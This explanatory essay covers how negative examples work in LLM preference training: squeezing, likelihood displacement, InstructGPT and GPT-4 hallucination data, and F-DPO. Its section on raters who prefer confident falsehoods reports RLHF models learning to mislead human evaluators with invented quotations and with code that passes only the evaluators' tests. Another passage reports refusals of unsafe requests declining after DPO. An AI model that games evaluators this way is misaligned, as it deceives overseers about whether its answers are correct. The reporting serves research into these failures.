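A language model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every possible next token $v$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $\pi_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of token $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -(1 - \pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

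The logit of every other token rises in proportion to that token's current probability. The result depends on whether the wrong answer was likely. The table treats each city as a single token and uses invented starting probabilities.

| Answer pushed down | Option | Before | Change in logit | After (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| | Canberra | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 |
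| | Melbourne | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.26 |
| Perth | Perth | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |
| | Sydney | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.68 |
| | Canberra | 0.35 | +0.35 | 0.31 |

Pushing down Sydney makes Canberra the most likely answer, but pushing down Perth makes Canberra less likely than before. In the Perth example, Sydney gains 0.08, of which 0.04 comes from Perth and the rest from Canberra. The step multiplies the probability of each remaining option by $e^{\pi_v}$ and divides everything by a common factor, which is about 1.61 in this example. A remaining option therefore gains only if its probability was above $\ln 1.61$, or about 0.48. In the Sydney example the factor is 0.95, so both other cities gain. Much smaller steps move the probabilities in the same directions.

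Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the option pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the other options always gains it. The remaining options tend to lose probability when the model already concentrates it on a few options, and they lose more when the option pushed down was unlikely. If Canberra had started as the most likely answer, pushing down Perth would have raised Canberra's probability.

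Training on a model's own answers reduces the danger, because the model rarely produces an unlikely answer. In Zhu and colleagues' gradient analysis, the changes in the logits are also multiplied by $\pi_y$, the probability of the penalized token. This makes the step against Perth a twentieth as large and leaves Canberra at about 0.35. The loss they used in training initially cancels this factor for each sampled answer, but the model gives "Perth" only once in 20 answers, so the average effect is the same. Their analysis also explains why penalizing wrong solutions does not ruin the model's grammar. The penalty hardly changes a token with probability near 1, because it is multiplied by $1-\pi_y$, which is then near zero.

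Rewarding correct answers and penalizing incorrect ones have the same aim on average, because the probabilities of all correct and all incorrect answers add up to one, and raising one total lowers the other by the same amount. The difference in results must therefore come from using a few samples and approximate updates. Rewarding a sampled correct solution moves probability towards that solution, while penalizing a sampled incorrect one spreads probability across all the alternatives.

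### The same method on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the method that trains on both correct and incorrect answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, negative-only training kept Pass@32 level with DAPO's. The same negative-only training made reasoning worse in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already fine-tuned to imitate a stronger one. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without improving steadily, and the model eventually produced garbled characters.

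Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to repeatedly penalizing likely tokens, which moves probability to irrelevant ones. This is the opposite of squeezing, and their other experiments reproduce both effects. Penalizing the likely tokens in wrong solutions more heavily raised entropy, while doing the same to unlikely tokens lowered it. Positive-only training caused a different problem in Qwen3-8B-Base, which learned to guess answers without working through the steps. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance decline after hundreds of steps of negative-only training, so the success of negative-only training depends on the model and on when training stops.

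### Squeezing in DPO

DPO can use answers written by people or other models, and the model being trained may give these answers very low probability. At the start of training, the weight in the DPO gradient does not correct for this, because it is 0.5 for every pair. For models that handle both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to "easy negatives", for which the weight often does not reduce the push on the rejected answer enough.

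Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect by training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the chosen answer, the rejected answer and several rewordings of each. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model the chosen answer one token at a time and recorded the probability of the most likely next token at each step. The log-likelihood of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than that of the chosen answers had risen during SFT.

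The favourite tokens reflect what the model preferred before DPO, so they need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. (The later section on FLAME takes up whether the source of the answers also matters for factual accuracy.)

### When the chosen answer falls too

The softmax example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen answer, which should help. With one-token answers and logits that can move independently, this push cancels the side effects. Preferring Canberra to Perth would raise Canberra's logit by 1, lower Perth's by 1 and leave Sydney's unchanged, so Canberra's probability would rise from 0.35 to 0.61. But in real models, the chosen answer often becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

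The DPO loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, because it depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose the correct answer, Canberra, starts at 0.30 and the wrong answer, Sydney, at 0.50. If Canberra rises to 0.60 and Sydney falls to 0.10, the ratio of Canberra to Sydney increases tenfold. If Canberra falls to 0.03 and Sydney to 0.005, the ratio also increases tenfold and the loss is the same, but 96.5% of the probability now belongs to other answers. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a model that minimises the DPO loss still minimises it if its probabilities for all the answers in the data shrink by a common factor and the remainder goes to any other answers.

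Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can move probability away from the preferred answer even with a single prompt and one-token answers. Their prompts asked a model to agree or disagree with a statement. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" moved probability towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". This displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of the same word gained.

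The explanation is that a model cannot move its logits independently. Each logit is the inner product of a hidden vector, which the network computes from the text so far, and a vector $W_z$ belonging to token $z$. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the chosen token and $y^-$ the rejected one. Apart from a term that is the same for all other tokens, the log-probability of another token $z$ then changes in proportion to

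$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

A simplified model with one dimension, agreement, shows how training that favours "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Let "Yes" have the value +1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is $-1-(-2) = +1$, which points towards agreement. A step of size 1 in this direction changes the logits by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The logit for "No" rises relative to the logit for "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit for "Yes" rises relative to both.

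Longer answers bring in the hidden vectors at every position. To measure the similarity of a pair, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden vectors over the chosen answer and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

They ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict displacement. Scores were often high when the rejected answer was longer, because nearly all the inner products between hidden vectors are positive and a longer answer contributes more of them.

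Training on pairs of similar answers caused the failure with unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each request from the model and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so these pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. These results show that using on-policy negatives does not by itself prevent displacement.

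GRPO can have a similar problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers frequently lose probability or gain very little during GRPO training, and named this "lazy likelihood displacement".

### Remedies

The simplest remedy adds an imitation term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

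The added term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, weighted by $\lambda$. It makes the loss depend on the chosen answer's own probability as well as on the gap. In the example above, it penalizes Canberra's fall to 0.03. Razin and colleagues found that the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but refusals rose more when they filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again above that, so the filter discards most of the data. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models also avoided the problem.

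Ren and Sutherland proposed training on both the preferred and the rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected answer is more likely before DPO pushes it down. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained the ordinary way 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the ordinary model. The comparison did not test factual accuracy. When the rejected answers are false, the method is risky because the model first learns to imitate them and DPO then has to undo that.

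In reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues kept the correct solutions but gave them a tenth of the normal weight. This matched PPO's accuracy on MATH and preserved most of the benefit at $k=256$ (last row of the Pass@k table). It also avoided the decline during long training. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving correct solutions half the weight of incorrect ones. Their method, A3PO, weights individual tokens. Early in training, it gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong solutions and unlikely tokens in correct ones, then gradually removes the difference. They report that it worked on three models and five reasoning benchmarks.

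Another approach changes the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimization calculates each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which favours solutions whose loss stays low under small changes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this to the logits, building on Ren and Sutherland's analysis of squeezing.

### From mathematics to facts

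A negative example is most useful when the model was likely to give the wrong answer and the right answer already has a fair amount of probability. The mathematics experiments largely met the second condition. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 96.9% of the MATH test problems at least once in 256 attempts.

Negative examples help less with facts that the model never learned. Suppose it gives ten possible birth years for an obscure person a probability of 0.10 each. One training step against a wrong year raises the other nine to about 0.107, and eight of those are also wrong. Training could eventually find the right year by elimination, but that would not help with the next person's birth year, whereas a better habit of reasoning can help with new problems. Negative examples can do more for a fact like Australia's capital, where the model has learned the answer but sometimes gives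 a more plausible-sounding wrong one. They can also move probability to abstaining, if the model already has some tendency to abstain.

The diversity that negative-only training preserves is also less useful for factual questions. A reader who asks for a birth year usually sees one answer, so Pass@1 matters more than Pass@256. On Pass@1, negative-only training did not beat the best other method on any of the three benchmarks. Tang and colleagues also found that negative-only training made answers longer. Longer reasoning may help with mathematics, but a longer biography usually contains more claims and a larger share of errors.

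Long factual answers make it hard to find negatives that are both likely and distinct from the preferred answer. Two biographies sampled from the same model are likely under that model, but they may share most of their claims, and similar pairs cause displacement. Near-misses were the most useful negatives in the Likra experiment. But DPO trains a single model on both correct and wrong answers, whereas Likra trained a separate copy on each, so the near-misses could not lower the probability of correct answers in the copy trained on correct answers.

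*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) shows the same difficulty in a model that answers questions by querying a search engine. In one example, a correct and an incorrect attempt had almost the same plan, sent equivalent queries and retrieved identical text. GRPO penalized the incorrect attempt's plan and queries along with its answer, so the penalty also fell on tokens nearly identical to those in the correct attempt. In another example, the correct attempt made one search and answered "Sam-I-Am". The incorrect one began with a long passage of reasoning containing many unlikely tokens before answering "The first-person narrator", and the penalties on those tokens added up.

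## Human comparisons in deployed assistants: InstructGPT, GPT-4 and their successors

OpenAI trained its assistants on human comparisons before most of the experiments described so far, and used a much wider range of requests. Its publications on InstructGPT (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) explain how it included judgements about truth in the training data. More recent reports on commercial models give many error rates but much less detail about how the models were trained.

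### What InstructGPT's labellers were told

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank answers for training and to judge the finished models. For the training data, they told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A contractor who followed the training instructions could therefore reject the more truthful of two answers if the other was more helpful.

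The guidelines for the final evaluation describe a truthful answer as one that is accurate and does not mislead. For example, a summary should not add details missing from the source, and an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise, not reply that the reason is unclear. Under the guidelines, labellers were still supposed to prefer the less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law.

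Labellers also answered yes or no to whether an answer contained a hallucination. The reward model learned only from the rankings, so this mark measured hallucinations without penalizing them. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, and they generally told contractors to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked. (The next section deals with raters who prefer a confident falsehood.)

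Labellers were instructed to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which seems to have made InstructGPT sometimes hedge even when the answer was obvious. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general.

### Did RLHF make hallucination worse?

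People often cite InstructGPT as evidence that RLHF makes a model hallucinate more than supervised fine-tuning does. Ouyang and colleagues give rates for GPT-3 (41%) and InstructGPT (21%) in their text, but not for the supervised model. The charts in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced the models in January 2022, include all three:

| Model | Answers with made-up information | TruthfulQA score |
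|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT (RLHF) | 17.2% | 41.3% |

The first column measures unsupported claims in closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should use only the supplied text. The second column measures false claims using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions on which a higher score is better. Both columns combine models of different sizes.

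The common claim holds for made-up information, which InstructGPT produced more than twice as often as the supervised model, but not for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where InstructGPT scored twice as high as that model. InstructGPT also made up information less than half as often as GPT-3. Its rate is 21% in the paper and 17.2% in the chart, both well above the supervised model's 7.8%.

These figures do not prove that the human comparisons caused the increase, because the table does not show one model before and after RLHF. The supervised model in the table went through the example answers 16 times. The RLHF models started from a different supervised model, which went through them only twice and also trained on some of GPT-3's original training text. InstructGPT continued training on that text during reinforcement learning.

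The supervised model may also have given shorter answers. Labellers wrote about nine tenths of its training prompts, and the example answers to those prompts had a median length of 18 tokens. In a separate test of toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised model was producing very short or degenerate answers. Length matters because the labellers marked whole answers, and a longer answer has more chances to include something unsupported. If each claim has a 4% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the probability that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one is

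$$1 - 0.96^{\,n}$$

This gives 7.8% for two claims and 18.5% for five. A difference in length could therefore produce a gap like the one in the table even if both models were equally reliable on each claim. Another possible cause is the instruction to put helpfulness first, since an invented detail can make a summary look more informative.

The gain on TruthfulQA did not extend to the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When prompted to say "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and did so more reliably than GPT-3.

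### Comparison data for GPT-4

InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers for overall quality. For GPT-4, OpenAI also collected comparisons specifically about hallucinations. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes separate methods for false claims and unsupported claims.

To reduce false claims, OpenAI started with ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, then collected additional labelled comparisons and used them to train its reward models. Starting from flagged answers directs the labelling towards errors that OpenAI's models actually make. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so this source probably misses many plausible errors on obscure subjects.

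For unsupported claims, GPT-4 generated the comparisons itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. It receives the prompt and its answer, with an instruction to list every hallucination. If it finds none, the process moves on without making a pair.
3. It rewrites the answer without the hallucinations on the list.
4. It checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the original and the new answer as a comparison pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

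Suppose an article reports that a town has approved a new bridge, and GPT-4's summary adds that the bridge will cost $4 million. GPT-4 lists the price as a hallucination, removes it and finds no errors in the new version. The original summary becomes the rejected answer, and the corrected one becomes the chosen answer.

Two answers written independently can differ in tone, structure and length as well as accuracy, so a reward model must learn which difference decided the comparison. Here the answers can be almost identical apart from the invented detail. Training on such similar pairs with DPO can cause likelihood displacement, but OpenAI used them to train a reward model. The language model then learned from the scores its own answers received, not directly from the pairs.

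The method's weakness is that GPT-4 checks its own output. If it misses an invented detail in both checks, the detail can remain in the chosen answer. If it wrongly flags a supported detail, the pair trains the reward model to prefer an answer without it. The easiest way to fix a hallucination is to delete it, so the chosen answers may be shorter on average and the reward model may learn to favour brevity.

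### How much GPT-4 improved

On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations (false claims) and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones (unsupported claims). These results don't isolate the effect of the new comparisons, because GPT-4 also had a different pre-trained model.

The tests also resembled the training data. OpenAI built the open-domain test from real-world answers flagged as not factual, the same source as its training data. For the closed-domain test, it used both GPT-4 and human evaluation. If GPT-4 consistently fails to detect some kind of unsupported claim, it would do so both when making the training pairs and when grading the results.

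TruthfulQA allows a better comparison, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 on it before and after post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pre-training). The pre-trained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF post-training improved it greatly. According to the GPT-4 system card, measures against hallucination raised accuracy from 30% in an earlier version to about 60%, but the card does not say what else changed between the versions.

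RLHF probably did not add much knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of the academic and professional exams that OpenAI used, the model scored equally well on average before and after RLHF. As in the Likra and mathematics experiments, training seems to have changed how the model used its existing knowledge.

The TruthfulQA result still has weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI did not check whether benchmark questions had appeared in the RLHF data. GPT-4 also chose between ready-made answers, whose wording can reveal which one is right, as with the multiple-choice benchmarks discussed earlier.

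### Calibration after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. To test this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

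Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin.

OpenAI plotted the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answer options A, B, C and D against its accuracy on a subset of MMLU. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, but post-training significantly worsened its calibration.

The pre-trained model starts out well calibrated because of its loss function. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers multiplying the probability of every answer whose probability exceeds a threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. If some $s$ slightly above or below 1 lowered the loss, the model would be underconfident or overconfident, and a simple adjustment could fix this. Pre-training minimises this loss, so it tends to remove such errors.

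RLHF has a different objective. Its optimal model, given by the earlier formula, multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 60% and the only alternative 40%, and the first answer is right in 60% of such cases. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, a reward 0.05 points higher for the first answer multiplies its odds by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, and raises the model's confidence in it from 60% to about 95%. The new model is then overconfident unless the answers that the reward model favours are correct about 95% of the time. Training stops well short of this optimum, but it pushes the probabilities in the same direction.

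Worse calibration need not mean more false answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) interprets the GPT-4 plots as a trade-off in which post-training reduces hallucinations but increases calibration error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the extreme example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does simple sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text poorly. In practice, however, losing calibration makes a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to when it should abstain. The GPT-4 plots also cover only multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how well calibrated the model is when it writes its own answers.

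### Error rates reported in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's recent system cards report both the share of claims that are incorrect and the share of answers with at least one major error. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error. Aigazine reports these later figures for the "Thinking" versions:

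| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the answers. The rates rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 before falling again, so a newer model is not always more accurate. The 9.6% and 1.1% figures are both for GPT-5 but come from different comparisons, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

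At such low error rates, the grader's mistakes matter. A grader that wrongly flags one correct claim in 200 adds about half a percentage point to the error rate, more than the 0.3 points that separate GPT-5 Thinking from GPT-5.2 Thinking. These false flags cancel out in the comparison only if they are equally common for both models.

Creative Collaboration (2026) reports that Anthropic gives no single hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic separately measures factual hallucinations, including whether the model admits that it does not know something; input hallucinations, such as inventing the contents of a file or pretending to have a tool; and whether the model corrects a user's false premise. Another test, MASK, checks whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, so a model can pass while being wrong if it sticks to what it believes. The article's headline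 gives Opus 4.7 a "92% honesty rate", which does not mean that 8% of its answers are false.

Independent tests can produce much higher numbers, partly because they define the rate differently. The commentator karozieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, cites hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark counts only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them when it could have abstained:

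$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions} - \text{correct answers}}$$

One model might answer 55 of 100 questions correctly and 39 incorrectly, and abstain on 6. Of the 45 questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 39 incorrectly, so its hallucination rate is 87%. Another might answer 45 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstain on 35. Its rate is 20 out of 55, or 36%. The first model gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, so which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

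Developers say little about the training behind these numbers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, calls reducing hallucinations a core training objective and reports that the model beat earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Neither statement identifies the part of the training responsible. OpenAI had already withheld details of GPT-4's dataset and training method, citing competition and safety.

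### Isolating the negative examples

Successive commercial models can differ in pre-training data, size, reasoning and access to search, as well as in preference data, and any of these differences can reduce errors. For example, a model with a search tool can look up a birth year that it would otherwise guess, even if its training never penalized wrong guesses.

A developer could isolate the effect of the negative examples by training two copies of the same model on the same prompts and chosen answers, and including the rejected answers for only one copy. The developer would then turn search off, count each copy's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and compare answer lengths. No developer appears to have published this comparison for a deployed assistant. Of the results above, InstructGPT's come closest, but the two models differed in more than their use of human comparisons.

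Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) follows one model through the stages of post-training. It uses SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Phi-4 very rarely answers correctly. As post-training progressed, the model left more and more of these questions unanswered. The size of the pre-trained model cannot explain this change, since it stayed the same, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the negative examples from that of the other post-training data.

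Phi-4's score on the benchmark nevertheless fell. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions attempted. If a model attempts all 100 questions and gets 10 right, both shares and the score are 10%. If after training it attempts only 20 and gets 5 right, the shares are 5% and 25%, and the score drops to about 8.3%, even though wrong answers have fallen from 90 to 15. The Phi-4 team considered the final model's behaviour better despite its lower score.

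## When raters prefer a confident falsehood

In RLHF, raters decide which answers become negative examples. If a rater believes a fluent but false answer and prefers it to a true one, the true answer becomes the negative example, and training makes it less likely.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two tasks that have known correct answers. In the first, a model answers a question about a passage from the QuALITY dataset by picking one of two options and writing an argument for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens. In the second, the model writes a Python program for a problem from the APPS benchmark. The program counts as correct only if it passes every unit test, and each problem has 34 tests on average.

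The researchers trained two reward models for the questions. The task-specific one learned from human verdicts on answers and arguments, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly judged a program by trying two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one for each task.

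To measure the effect on people, the researchers hired 35 evaluators for the questions and 10 students with Python experience for the programs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted as right, before → after RLHF |
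|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how convincing the mistakes were. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Their overall approval rose by only 6 points while their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24, which suggests they also accepted fewer correct answers.

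Evaluators made at least as much effort after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the answers had changed. The earlier model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, whereas the trained model argued consistently, supported its mistakes with more believable invented quotations and statistics, and wrote programs that were harder to read. One of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's first test.

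### Training on the answer key

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with an oracle reward taken from the answer key. It rewarded the correct option for questions and passing all the tests for programming. Accuracy then improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than before. The effect therefore came from a reward that could penalize correct but unconvincing answers and favour convincing mistakes, not from reinforcement learning alone.

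On the question-answering task, however, the control changed two things. The oracle reward was always correct, but it also didn't depend on the argument, so the model had no reason to become more persuasive. Evaluators generally found its arguments unconvincing and tended to mark themselves as unsure. The programming control is a better comparison because both rewards depended only on unit tests. After the model was trained on the full set of tests, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

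### A judge without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the language model. According to a check with GPT-4o, this left too little information to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument but none of the story, so they could learn which arguments sounded right but could not check them against the text.

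Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward, but switched to Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the story short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific run or the programming run. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

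Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long inputs, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long article. But they had mentioned neither choice in their paper and had described their setup as standard practice.

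The human measurements still count because the evaluators accepted more wrong answers even though they had the passage. But the experiment shows what happens when the training judge cannot check the facts, and does not estimate how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The result matters most when raters rely on general impressions, such as when judging whether a biography of an obscure person is accurate.

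### How often raters choose the false answer

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had a model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then inserted factual errors into one of them. Three annotators compared the answers. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and preferred the answer without the inserted errors in 76.8% of the rest. They therefore preferred the answer with the inserted errors in about 19% of all pairs.

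Those 19 are misordered preference pairs, in which the chosen answer is less accurate than the rejected one. DPO would train the model towards the inserted errors in each of them. The study does not show why the annotators chose wrongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest time limits and fatigue, and cite earlier work in which an assertive tone distorted how many errors people noticed. (A preference for longer answers, which the next section but one covers, could have a similar effect.)

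Raters do no better when they check single sentences. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to use online research to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual verdicts matched those of high-quality raters 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict for each sentence matched 80.6% of the time.

### Swapping misordered pairs

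Chaduvula and colleagues tried to repair misordered pairs before training. Their method, factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO), gives each answer a label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. The difference between the labels of the rejected and the chosen answer is

$$\Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

If $\Delta h$ is −1, the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, so the method swaps them. Suppose a rater preferred a confident answer praising Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra":

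| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | $h_w$ | $h_l$ | $\Delta h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | Sydney | Canberra | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After the swap | Canberra | Sydney | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Ordinary DPO would make the Sydney answer more likely, but after the swap it is the negative example. Pairs with equal labels keep their original order, even if both answers are false.

The second change concerns the margin $m$, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. F-DPO subtracts a penalty from it:

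$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\right]$$

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 100$. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier worked example, the weight on the swapped pair starts at $\sigma(10)$, or almost 1, instead of 0.5. At a margin of 20, where ordinary DPO has reduced the weight to 0.12, it is still above 0.999. This addresses the DPO weakness described earlier, that the weight can fade while a false answer is still more likely than the true one. But it also removes most of the limit that a falling weight places on further training, and it does not prevent likelihood displacement.

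The formula also explains why the exact value of $\lambda$ matters little. With the same $\beta$, the starting weight is 0.88 at $\lambda = 20$ and 0.99 at $\lambda = 50$, so raising $\lambda$ further barely increases it. Chaduvula and colleagues found strong results at 20, similar results from 50 to 100, and diminishing returns above that.

They began with about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, whose preferences came from both people and models, and added pairs with deliberately corrupted answers. Of the 45,000 pairs in the final set, 20,000 had a factual chosen answer and a non-factual rejected one, 15,000 had two factual answers, and 10,000 had two answers containing hallucinations.

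### Results on seven models

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each trained model's answers from 0 to 10 for factuality. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5:

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
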